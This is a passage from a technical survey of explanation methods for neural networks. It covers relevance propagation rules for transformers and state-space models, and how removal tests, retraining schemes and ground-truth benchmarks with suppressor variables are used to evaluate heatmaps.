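Marking the weights and divisors as constants with PyTorch's "detach" function and then running ordinary gradient × input applies these formulas without programming them separately. On film reviews from the SST-2 data set, this took an average of 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 for unmodified gradient × input and 0.024 for the prediction itself.

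The experiments covered nine data sets of film reviews, tweets, dialogue, molecules and handwritten digits converted into graphs. On SST-2 and the digits, Ali and colleagues compared the total relevance with the output score. The totals from their method followed the score closely, apart from small differences that they attributed to biases. On the digits, the totals from gradient × input were almost anticorrelated with the score.

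The new rules also performed best on all nine data sets in a test that adds features to an empty input, most relevant first, and measures how quickly the correct class's probability rises. On SST-2 the score rose from 0.847 with gradient × input to 0.908 with the new rules. Freezing only the attention weights gave 0.855, while freezing only the divisor in layer normalisation gave 0.907, which is nearly all of the gain.

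Ali and colleagues then looked for gender bias in DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. In their analysis, Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the prediction most strongly towards positive, while "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro" were among those that pushed it most strongly towards negative. The researchers saw it as an advantage that they needed no artificial sentences. But swapping names would have shown whether the names themselves affect the score, as cutting out the source tag did for the horse classifier.

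### AttnLRP and the softmax

Freezing the attention weights leaves the queries and keys without relevance, so the explanation can't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore propagates relevance through the weights as well. The LXT package implements this method.

AttnLRP splits each product equally. If an attention layer's output is $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip}$, with attention weights $A$ and values $V$, a weight receives

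$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R(O_{jp}).$$

The values receive the same terms, summed over $j$ instead of $p$. The factor of 2 halves each share to restore conservation, and $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The same rule then splits each score's relevance between the query and the key.

Between these two products, the relevance has to pass through the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues expand the softmax at the actual scores. The derivative of output $s_j$ with respect to score $x_i$ is $s_j(1 - s_j)$ if $i = j$ and $-s_i s_j$ otherwise. Multiplying each derivative by the score and rescaling the result to the incoming relevance gives

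$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)\Big).$$

Achtibat and colleagues assign the remaining relevance to the constant term of the expansion, which they treat like a neuron's bias. They argue that the softmax has a built-in bias because it still outputs $1/N$ for each of $N$ scores when they are all zero. In the two-token example, if the weight of 3/4 has a relevance of 1 and the other weight has none, the first score receives 1.10 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.27, the second receives nothing, and the constant term absorbs 0.73. They still count this as conservation, but the absorbed share never reaches the tokens.

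Earlier methods avoided this loss by spreading the constant term over the scores or by passing relevance straight through the softmax. A score of zero can then receive relevance, and the next rule down divides by that zero. Achtibat and colleagues tested both variants on the language model LLaMa 2-7b, using a passage about Mount Everest and a question about how high a 1922 expedition climbed. The relevances reached magnitudes of about $10^{15}$, whereas those from AttnLRP and from frozen attention weights stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP highlighted the correct number in the passage most strongly, while freezing the weights put a lot of relevance on the start-of-text marker.

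The main comparison used 3,200 images and 4,000 texts. For the first three rows below, the score is the difference between the model's output when the least relevant features are removed first and its output when the most relevant features are removed first. For the question-answering data set SQuAD, the score is the share of questions for which the most relevant token lay inside the annotated answer.

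| Model and data | Gradient × input | Frozen attention weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet photographs | 0.80 | 2.53 | 6.19 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The first row overstates the benefit of the attention rules because AttnLRP also uses the γ-rule in the linear layers of ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. When the method that freezes the weights also uses the γ-rule, it scores 6.06, so the softmax and product rules add only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters. The gains on LLaMa 2-7b are larger. The large gap on Mixtral is consistent with the model's extra softmax and multiplication steps, but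 the SQuAD rows measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to neurons inside the model. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the language model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a neuron that responds to text about cold. When Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. The edit confirms that these neurons can influence the output, but it is weak evidence for the first neuron's relevance because amplifying the second may have been enough to change the output.

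### State-space models

Mamba models process sequences without attention. They carry a state $h_t$ from one token to the next:

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

The matrices $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, so these equations also contain products of varying quantities. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) applied Ali and colleagues' analysis and found three places where gradient × input violates conservation.

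They treat the three matrices as constants. They do the same with the factor $\sigma(x)$ in the SiLU activation function, $x\,\sigma(x)$, so all the relevance goes to $x$. Each Mamba block also multiplies its output by a gate that depends on the same input, and there they make half of the product constant:

$$y = \tfrac12\, z_A z_B + \tfrac12\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{const}}.$$

Applied to the product of 0.5 and 4, this gives each factor 1, the same as the equal split in AttnLRP.

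Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested language models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. On short medical biographies, MambaLRP's feature-removal scores were 3.91, 4.23 and 7.08, while a version of LRP with only the repair for normalisation scored 2.22, 3.46 and 5.31. On Vim-S, a Mamba model for images, MambaLRP scored 4.72. The score fell to 0.14 without the rule for the three matrices, to 4.02 without the gate rule, and to 4.62 without the SiLU rule.

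One heatmap for Vim-S put relevance on a Chinese watermark in the photograph, a shortcut like the source tag on the horse pictures. In texts of up to 8,192 tokens, most relevance fell on the last few tokens, but some fell on much earlier passages. For example, when the language model completed a sentence with the year of an album's release, earlier dates in the text received relevance.

### Problems with the equal split and the softmax rule

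You and colleagues showed that when relevance is repeatedly split equally between the factors of a product, each factor's share depends on where the brackets are. The product 2 × 3 × 4 is 24. If a program computes it as (2 × 3) × 4, the factors receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. They would receive 8 each if the program split the product three ways at once instead of propagating relevance through one multiplication at a time.

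Standard attention has a softmax between its two multiplications, which fixes their order. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so programmers can group the multiplications either way. You et al. built both versions of a small linear-attention network trained to recognise handwritten digits, using the same weights. The two versions computed the same function, but their AttnLRP relevances had a correlation of only 0.79.

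They also questioned the softmax rule. When several scores are large but similar, the attention weights are nearly uniform and the local derivative reveals little about the effect of removing a token. They removed single tokens from inputs to BERT, an older language model, and compared the change in the score with each token's relevance. On SST, a set of film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 with frozen attention weights and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25, respectively. Freezing the weights helped most in the middle and later layers.

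Removing one token at a time is an imperfect reference because the separate effects may not add up to the output. In the product of 2, 3 and 4, setting any factor to zero lowers the result by 24, so the three effects add up to 72. On a test that removes many tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better than frozen weights on SST (0.83 against 0.79) but worse on IMDB (6.36 against 6.75). Achtibat and colleagues had found that AttnLRP did better on IMDB with LLaMa 2-7b, so neither method is better for every model.

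According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and had none for the activation functions in the ordinary layers between them. Some of AttnLRP's measured advantage over this method may therefore come from differences in how the implementations handle these activation functions.

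Other recent work extends the method. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that explanations of transformers also need to assign relevance to token positions. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to the elementary operations recorded by an automatic differentiation library. Users then don't have to write rules for each architecture, but if relevance is repeatedly split equally between factors, each factor's share would still depend on how the code groups its multiplications. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP-style rules to forecasting models and averages the absolute relevance of each input variable over many examples. This ranks the variables, but the averages no longer add up to any prediction.

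### Which rules still come from a Taylor expansion

The softmax rule follows more directly from a first-order expansion than the other attention rules do. Achtibat and colleagues expand at the actual input, whereas the original DTD used a root point. Their rule is therefore gradient × input for the softmax layer alone, with the incoming relevance divided among the scores and a constant term.

Ali and colleagues justified freezing the attention weight by conservation and test results, but the rule can also be derived from a Taylor expansion at a root. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, their product has a root where the weight is still 0.5 and the value is 0. The gradient there is (0, 0.5), so the expansion assigns 0 to the weight and 2 to the value, with no remainder. In a real transformer, however, it may be impossible to reach this root by changing the input, because the same token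 supplies both the value and the key that helps determine the weight.

No root gives the equal split, because at least one factor is zero at any root of the product, so at most one factor can receive relevance. Achtibat and colleagues expand at the actual input, where each factor gets 2 and the constant term is −2. They divide the constant term equally, leaving each factor with 1. They also derive the split from Shapley values. If both factors start at zero and switch to their actual values one after the other, the one that switches last adds the whole 2, and averaging over the two orders gives 1 each. The Shapley argument is sounder for a single product, but it doesn't determine how to group several products.

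For layer normalisation, Achtibat and colleagues use an expansion at zero to derive a rule that passes relevance through the division unchanged. With an $\epsilon$ of one millionth, the slope at zero is 1,000, but the layer multiplies a centred input with a variance of 1 by only about 1. The first-order term is about a thousand times too large, so the constant term has to cancel almost all of it. The derivation still produces the rule because each output in this expansion depends on only one input, which receives all the relevance however large the error is. The fact that the rule conserves relevance is a more convincing reason to use it than this derivation.

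Only conservation and test scores support the rules for Mamba. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze half of the gated product because this performed better than freezing one factor. Results also support using the γ-rule in vision transformers, where it reduces noise and raises the removal scores, but users have to tune γ for each model and data set.

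## Testing an explanation by removing features

AttnLRP's better scores on LLaMa 2-7b, like most of the scores in the previous section, came from removal tests. If the features highlighted by an explanation are the ones the network used, removing them should lower the network's output score faster than removing other features. Researchers usually call this test pixel-flipping, even when the features are words or image patches.

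### Pixel-flipping and the average drop

The explanation ranks the features from most to least relevant. A program removes them one at a time in that order and records the score after each removal. A network needs a value for every input, so removing a pixel means overwriting it, for example with black or random noise. For text, Montavon and colleagues describe setting a word's embedding to zero.

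Suppose four features contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a score of 10, and removing a feature subtracts its contribution. If an explanation ranks the features in this order, removing them one at a time from the top lowers the score to 6, 3, 1 and then 0. If another explanation puts the feature contributing 1 first, followed by those contributing 2, 4 and 3, the score falls to 9, 7, 3 and then 0.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, condensed such curves into one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

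$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \Big\rangle.$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, and $L$ is the number of removals. The angle brackets mean an average over all images in the data set. AOPC is the average drop in the score, including the starting point, where the drop is zero.

| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average drop |
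|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, first ranking | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Score, second ranking | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Mean score over all possible orders | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5.0 |

The first ranking does better than a random order, and the second does worse. Some papers instead report the area under the curve, which in this example is the average score, 4.0 for the first ranking and 5.8 for the second. The AOPC is 10 minus this area, so a lower area means a higher AOPC.

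### The original comparison

Samek and colleagues compared their own method, LRP, with sensitivity analysis and deconvolution. Deconvolution, proposed by Zeiler and Fergus, sends a signal backwards through a convolutional network and discards its negative parts at every ReLU. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections: ILSVRC2012, which mostly shows objects, and MIT Places and SUN397, which show scenes. They classified the ILSVRC2012 images with one existing network and both sets of scenes with another.

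Samek and colleagues divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and overwrote the 100 most relevant squares with random values, which changed 15.7% of the image. They repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. Sensitivity analysis did worse than a random order on SUN397, although with the same network it beat a random order on MIT Places, at least at first. They attributed the SUN397 result to the images being unlike the network's training data, which they said makes its gradients less reliable.

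The result is good evidence against using sensitivity analysis to find the regions a classifier relies on. It is less informative about DTD, because the test covered LRP with the ε-rule and with the αβ-rule at α = 2, but not with the z⁺-rule. Montavon and colleagues tested DTD with pixel-flipping in their tutorial, using a network that recognises handwritten digits. They set patches of 4 by 4 pixels to black, and the score fell faster with DTD than with sensitivity analysis or gradient × input. They presented this test as an illustration of the procedure, and it is too small to rank the methods in general.

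Samek and colleagues also favoured LRP because its heatmaps compressed into smaller files. On ILSVRC2012, LRP's heatmaps averaged 154 kilobytes as PNG files, compared with 164 for deconvolution and 177 for sensitivity analysis. However, file size is no evidence of faithfulness, since a heatmap that highlighted a single pixel would compress even better.

### Choices that can reverse a ranking

Anyone running a removal test has to choose what replaces the removed features. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists the options, which include extending the neighbouring pixels, drawing values from other data and filling the gap with a generative model. According to Sarpong and Commey, the definition of an absent feature is a modelling choice. Its replacement value can be drawn without regard to the rest of the image or drawn to fit it. These two methods are equivalent only if the features are independent,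 and neighbouring pixels are not.

The colour used to cover parts of an image affects the result. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring image segments. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the classifier than filling them all with the same colour. The difference grew as the segments got smaller, because a small segment is often nearly one colour already.

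Black pixels can even be evidence for the predicted class. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) discuss pressure recordings of the oesophagus, where low values show that the normal muscle contractions are missing, a sign of disease. They were concerned with reference inputs for integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference to the input. Pixel-flipping has the same problem, because blacking out a region of such a recording could add signs of disease and raise the score.

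The size of the removed region can also change how the methods rank. In the 2017 journal version of *Evaluating the Visualization of What a DNN Has Learned*, Samek et al. repeated the comparison with squares of 1, 3, 5 and 19 pixels a side. LRP with the ε-rule ranked first at every size, but deconvolution beat sensitivity analysis only with squares of 9 and 19 pixels. The first-layer filters of these networks are 11 pixels wide, and deconvolution heatmaps contain many patterns that look like those filters. Overwriting a whole pattern disturbs the filter's response much more than overwriting one pixel of it.

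Some researchers remove the least relevant features first, in which case a good explanation keeps the score high for as long as possible. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, show how this choice interacts with the replacement. They compared LRP, integrated gradients and saliency, which is the absolute value of the gradient:

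| Replacement | Ranking, most relevant first | Ranking, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels from a random training image | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
| Inpainting by a diffusion model | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

Integrated gradients comes first in two of the four tests and last in the other two. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) points out that, for methods that give each feature a single relevance, adding features to an empty input produces the same inputs as removing them, in reverse order. Adding features is therefore not a further independent test. Adding the most relevant features first, as Ali and colleagues did with transformers, corresponds to removing the least relevant first.

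The comparison between explanations can also depend on when the test stops. In an experiment on two image classifiers in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, integrated gradients produced by far the steepest initial fall in the score, but the curve then flattened. The review links this to adversarial examples, in which changing a few pixels disrupts the network's output without removing much of what it had recognised. Suppose one ranking takes the score from 10 to 4, 4, 4 and 0 over four removals, and another takes it from 10 to 6, 3, 1 and 0. The first ranking produces the larger drop after one removal, but its average drop over the whole curve, including the starting point, is 5.6, against 6.0 for the second.

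Redundant features cause a different kind of error. Imagine a photograph with two irrelevant regions and two copies of a source tag, either of which is enough for a score of 10. If an explanation ranks both tags at the top, the score stays at 10 after the first removal and falls to 0 after the second, so the average drop is 6. If an explanation ranks one tag first and the other last, the score stays at 10 until the final removal, so the average drop is only 2, even though the explanation has correctly found a feature that is enough for the prediction. The winner-take-all rule for max-pooling can produce explanations of this kind. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) describe the same failure in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, for a mask whose complement also leads to the correct prediction.

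### Inputs the network never saw

A photograph with a hundred squares of noise in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the network's score may fall for that reason even if the squares covered nothing important. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats this as one of the most serious flaws of pixel-flipping. Removing scattered pixels isolates the remaining ones from their neighbours, and the study attributes the falling score to this isolation as well as to the lost information. A heatmap with scattered high values may therefore be rated better than it deserves.

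Samek et al. had chosen random noise partly because it tests the network on unnatural images. They also wanted to treat all regions equally and avoid the assumptions that a model for filling gaps realistically would introduce. In the tutorial of the same year, Montavon, Samek and Müller instead advised keeping the altered image as close to real data as possible so that the network continues to work reliably. Their advice suits the test better, since the question is how the network classified a normal photograph. But a realistic replacement can restore the evidence that the test was supposed to remove, for example if a generative model fills a hole in a picture of a dog by drawing the missing part of the dog.

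One response is to give unfamiliar inputs less weight in the average. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) applied this correction to the deletion score, where lower is better, and to RISE, a method that finds relevant regions by randomly masking an image many times. On ResNet-50, correcting RISE lowered the ordinary deletion score from 0.411 to 0.354 (14%) and the corrected score from 0.256 to 0.192 (25%). Corrected RISE did better on both scores, but it had an advantage on the corrected score because both used the same correction.

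Whether an altered image is unfamiliar depends on the network as well as the image. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks. The standard one soon lost confidence as patches of average colour covered the photograph. The other, whose training included many artificially altered images, still confidently predicted the right class when much of the photograph was covered. A person can't tell by looking at the altered photographs which ones a given network will handle well.

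Artificial images allow a cleaner solution. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated pictures of birds from which they could remove whole body parts.

### Retraining and leaks

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy in 2019, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It computes a heatmap for every image in the data set, overwrites a fixed share of the most relevant pixels in each, and trains a new network on the altered images. The network is then no longer tested on a kind of image that was missing from its training data. If its accuracy is much lower than the original network's, the removed pixels carried information about the class. The experimenter repeats this with larger shares, and with random pixels as a comparison.

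However, ROAR no longer tests the network that the heatmaps explain. If someone removed the source tags from the horse photographs and retrained the Fisher vector classifier, the new classifier could learn to recognise the horses themselves. Its accuracy might hardly fall, and the heatmaps that correctly exposed the tag would then score poorly. ROAR measures how much information about the class the data lose, which may be very different from the information one particular model used.

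Singh and colleagues add that ROAR can judge a method only over a whole data set, so it cannot assess an individual heatmap. It also takes a lot of computation, since testing five methods at five removal levels requires 25 training runs, and more if the runs are repeated to average out chance. Newer variants remove only some of the marked pixels and may fine-tune the existing network briefly instead of training a new one. This takes less computation, but fine-tuning still alters the model being tested.

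The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a heatmap marks exactly the strokes of handwritten digits, overwriting them leaves a 3-shaped hole in every picture of a 3, and a retrained network can learn to classify the digits by their holes. Accuracy then stays high even though the heatmap marked the right pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) analyses this problem by separating the information in the shape of the removed area from the information in the pixel values.

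The remedy proposed there is ROAD ("remove and debias"), which replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. If the neighbours of a missing pixel have values around 0.5, the new value is also near 0.5, so the edge of the hole is hard to detect. Filling a large hole requires solving a system of linear equations, because many of the missing pixels have neighbours that are missing too. ROAD does not retrain the network, so it tests the original model and takes far less computation than ROAR. It works best where neighbouring pixels are similar. A smooth patch in the middle of fine texture may still be unusual input for the network, and words in a sentence have no comparable average.

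### Separating the replacement from the ranking

Blücher and colleagues measured the overall effect of these choices. They created 40 tests by combining five replacement methods, four numbers of image segments (from 25 to 5,000) and the two ResNet-50 networks. They used each test to rank the same explanation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. Removing the most relevant segments first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first gave 23. They warn that someone who wanted to promote a particular method could pick the test in which it did best.

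Much of the disagreement comes from how fast removing segments in random order destroys the prediction. Let $r$ be the average area under the curve for random orders, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the replacement is so disruptive that $r$ is 0.1, removing the most relevant segments first can beat a random order by at most 0.1, so every method looks similar. Removing the least relevant first can beat it by up to 0.9. If the replacement is gentle and $r$ is 0.9, these limits swap. This fits the data, in which the spread between methods rose with $r$ when the most relevant segments were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and fell with $r$ when the least relevant were removed first (−0.92).

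Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two improvements over random. Writing $A_{\text{most}}$ and $A_{\text{least}}$ for the areas under the two curves, they define the symmetric relevance gain as

$$\mathrm{SRG} = (A_{\text{least}} - r) + (r - A_{\text{most}}) = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}}.$$

Subtracting a ranking's average score from the average for the reversed ranking cancels the random baseline. In the example with four features, reversing the first ranking makes the score fall to 9, 7, 4 and 0, with an average of 6.0. Subtracting the 4.0 for the original order gives a gain of 2.0. The second ranking has a gain of −1.6, and a random order has an expected gain of 0. Achtibat and colleagues used the same difference to evaluate AttnLRP.

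Over the 40 tests, SRG gave only 7 different rankings, and they disagreed only about neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the tests was 0.0005 with SRG, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 with the two one-sided measures. This consistency makes published results easier to compare, but SRG's rankings could still be wrong, because both curves rely on the same kind of replacement and the altered images are no more natural than before.

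In the final comparison, with 25 segments and a simple inpainting method, LRP had an SRG of 0.35. Saliency reached 0.25, integrated gradients 0.23 and gradient × input only 0.05, which is close to random. Shapley values scored highest, at 0.47, but they had an advantage because their calculation removed features in the same way as the test. When the calculation used a different replacement, their worst score was 0.40, still above LRP's. Shapley values need a great many runs of the network, but LRP needs only one backward pass. These results favour Shapley values for someone who has the computing power and is content with 25 large segments. The comparison gives only one score for LRP, so it doesn't help in choosing among LRP's rules.

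Most of this work concerns ordinary photographs. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) argue that explanation methods and measures developed for such photographs may not suit satellite and aerial images. They examined ten measures, including measures of faithfulness, on three data sets of such images.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A feature is necessary for a prediction if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if that feature alone produces the prediction. In the photograph with two source tags, each tag is sufficient and neither is necessary. Removing the most relevant features first mainly tests necessity, while adding them to an empty image tests sufficiency. An explanation that identifies only one of the two tags fails the first test and passes the second, so reporting the results separately is more informative than combining them.

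Singh and colleagues propose a measure called minimality-sufficiency integration (MSI), which also takes account of the size of the highlighted area. It splits the heatmap at a threshold and compares the network's accuracy on the pixels above the threshold with its accuracy on those below. It then gradually raises the threshold, comparing what happens when the network sees only the top pixels with what happens when the program deletes them. The two differences make up a base score, and MSI subtracts a penalty for size:

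$$\mathrm{MSI} = \text{base score} - \text{share of the image above the threshold}.$$

Two masks for the same image of a digit show the effect of the penalty. One covers 25% of the image and the other 89%, and both leave enough pixels visible for a correct prediction. They score nearly the same on ordinary tests, with deletion scores of 0.118 for both and insertion scores of 0.981 and 0.986. Their base scores are also close, at 0.864 and 0.868, but after the penalty the small mask has an MSI of 0.617 and the large one −0.019.

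The penalty is reasonable if the larger mask includes pixels that the network ignores. But some networks use most of the image, for instance to recognise a forest from its texture, and a heatmap that showed this would get a lower MSI. Singh and colleagues recommend searching for the threshold that gives the highest MSI for a model and data set, which adds a parameter that can affect comparisons. They also consider it a strength that MSI agrees better with human intuitions about good explanations. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this agreement is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. Singh and colleagues also train an explanation method with an approximation of MSI as its target, so that method's high MSI is partly a result of its training.

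### Order, size and sign

If a curve falls faster for the ranking than for random orders, the top-ranked features affect the score more, under that replacement, than features picked at random. This does not show that the ranking is the best possible one, because even 25 segments have about $10^{25}$ possible orders, too many to test. An AOPC averaged over thousands of images also gives little information about any single heatmap.

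Pixel-flipping uses only the order of the relevances. For the model with contributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the relevances (7, 1.5, 1, 0.5) and (16, −1, −2, −3) produce the same curve as the correct values. Both sets also add up to 10, so a conservation check would not reveal the errors either. A user who wants to report that one region accounts for 70% of a score therefore needs other evidence.

Blücher and colleagues mention a complementary test, sensitivity-n, that takes the amounts into account. It removes a fixed number of features at a time and compares the sum of their relevances with the resulting drop in the score. The earlier two-layer network shows how this differs from pixel-flipping. At the input (1, 2), with a score of 2, the z⁺-rule gives the relevances (2/3, 4/3), and gradient × input gives (−2, 4). Both rank the second input first, so pixel-flipping cannot distinguish them,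 even though they give the first input opposite signs.

Removing one input at a time does distinguish the z⁺-rule from gradient × input. Setting the first input to zero does not change the score, so the z⁺-rule is off by 2/3 and gradient × input by 2. Setting the second input to zero lowers the score by 4, from 2 to −2. Gradient × input matches this drop exactly, and the z⁺-rule is off by 8/3. Removing both inputs lowers the score by 2, and both explanations match that drop because they are conservative.

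## Testing against known answers

In removal tests, experimenters alter the input and infer what the network relied on from its response. They can instead construct a task whose correct explanation they know in advance, then compare heatmaps for ordinary inputs with that explanation. This avoids unnatural images, but researchers disagree about what a correct explanation should contain.

### Two meanings of ground truth

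Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of ground truth. It can mean the features responsible for the label in the data, or the features that influence the trained model's prediction, even if the model has learned a spurious relationship. In the horse photographs, a heatmap that highlights the source tag correctly shows what the Fisher vector classifier uses, even though the tag isn't what makes something a picture of a horse.

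An experimenter can write a model's function by hand and so know exactly which features it uses. Some benchmarks use hand-written rules as the classifier, but these can only test explanation methods that need just inputs and outputs, which rules out LRP and DTD. A hand-built ReLU network could test them, but its weights may differ greatly from trained weights. Also, as with the product of two inputs, knowing the function doesn't always determine how much relevance each feature should get.

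More commonly, the experimenter controls the data by putting the information about the label in known places, then trains a network as usual. If the network is accurate on new examples, it must have used at least some of that information, though it may have used other features too. The experimenter can also generate images from removable parts and measure how much each part matters to the trained network.

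### A feature that the model needs but the label does not

The two meanings come apart in a case that Haufe and colleagues described in 2014. A label depends on a signal $s$, and a sensor measures the signal with noise $d$ added. A second sensor measures only the noise, which is independent of the signal:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s.$$

$x_2$ alone predicts the label no better than guessing. But the model needs $x_2$ to remove the noise from $x_1$, and with both features it recovers the signal perfectly. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

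With a signal of 2 and noise of 1, the input is (3, 1) and the output is 2. The rules from the earlier sections divide it as follows:

| Rule | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | −1 |
| z⁺ | 2 | 0 |
| w² | 1 | 1 |
| zᴮ, with bounds 0 and 4 | 1 | 1 |

Gradient × input matches the model's behaviour, since setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 1. The z⁺-rule assigns no relevance to the suppressor, which seems right with respect to the label, but this result depends on the sign of the noise in the first sensor. If the noise entered negatively, so that $x_1 = s - d$, the model would compute $x_1 + x_2$. The same signal and noise would give the input (1, 1), and the z⁺-rule would assign 1 to each feature. The suppressor would then receive half of the relevance, although its role had not changed.

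### Should a suppressor receive relevance?

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, argue that it should not. They propose that a feature can count as important only if it has a statistical association with the label:

$$x_j \text{ is important} \ \Rightarrow\ x_j \text{ and the label are statistically dependent.}$$

Their example is a medical test based on a marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately if it knows the patient's sex, because it can subtract the normal level for that sex. A clinician who sees that sex was important to the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that the disease is linked to sex. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls relevance assigned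 to suppressors, such as sex in this example, a false positive.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor may change the prediction without affecting the disease. It also argues that an explanation that highlights suppressors can't help people find confounders, because people would first have to know which highlighted features are associated with the label.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues hold the model-centred view that an explanation should describe how the model reached its prediction. In the medical example, entering the wrong sex would change the diagnosis, and a heatmap that assigned no relevance to sex would hide this. Wilming and colleagues don't deny that the model uses the suppressor, but they object that people will take "important to the model" to mean "related to the disease".

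The model-centred view is more useful for checking a network. If an explanation assigns relevance to a feature, a user can use the data alone to test whether that feature is associated with the label. But if the explanation leaves out every suppressor, the user cannot tell from the data alone that the network depends on one.

The proposed condition also fails when features are informative only in combination. Suppose the label is whether two fair coins landed on the same side. Neither coin alone is associated with the label, so the condition would exclude both, even though together they determine the label. Wilming and colleagues call their definition preliminary, and their experiments use linear data, where this problem doesn't arise.

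Pixel-flipping cannot settle the dispute because it already measures influence on the model. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) calculated the pixel-flipping result for the best possible linear classifier on data of this kind, with labels of −1 and 1. They removed a feature by setting its weight to zero and measured the increase in the squared error. If the noise has a variance of 1 in both features and a correlation of 0.8 between them, their formulas give an increase of 1.12 for the informative feature and 0.39 for the suppressor.

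The 2021 paper tested DTD and LRP on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners and a distracting pattern in the upper left and upper right, with random noise over the whole image. The upper right corner therefore contained no information about the label, but a classifier could use it to remove the distraction from the upper left. Wilming and colleagues generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained a single-layer network. They scored heatmaps by how well the size of the relevances separated the signal pixels from the rest.

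Even when the network was almost perfectly accurate, DTD and two LRP rules (the z-rule and the αβ-rule with α = 2) assigned substantial relevance to the upper right corner. The LRP rules gave it more relevance than the lower left corner, which contained only signal. DTD and LRP had moderate scores, and DTD's varied widely between images. Methods that learn from the data which directions to ignore scored almost perfectly, but their heatmaps barely resembled the individual images they were supposed to explain. The scores for DTD and LRP show that their heatmaps are unreliable guides to which pixels are associated with the label. The heatmaps may still have represented the network accurately, because the upper right corner was useful for its predictions. The network had only one layer, so the test didn't assess propagation through hidden layers.

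### Questions about computer-generated scenes

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020; journal version 2022) tested deeper propagation on a network that answers questions about images. They generated 10,000 images, each showing 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface. The objects varied in shape, size, colour and material, and often partly hid one another.

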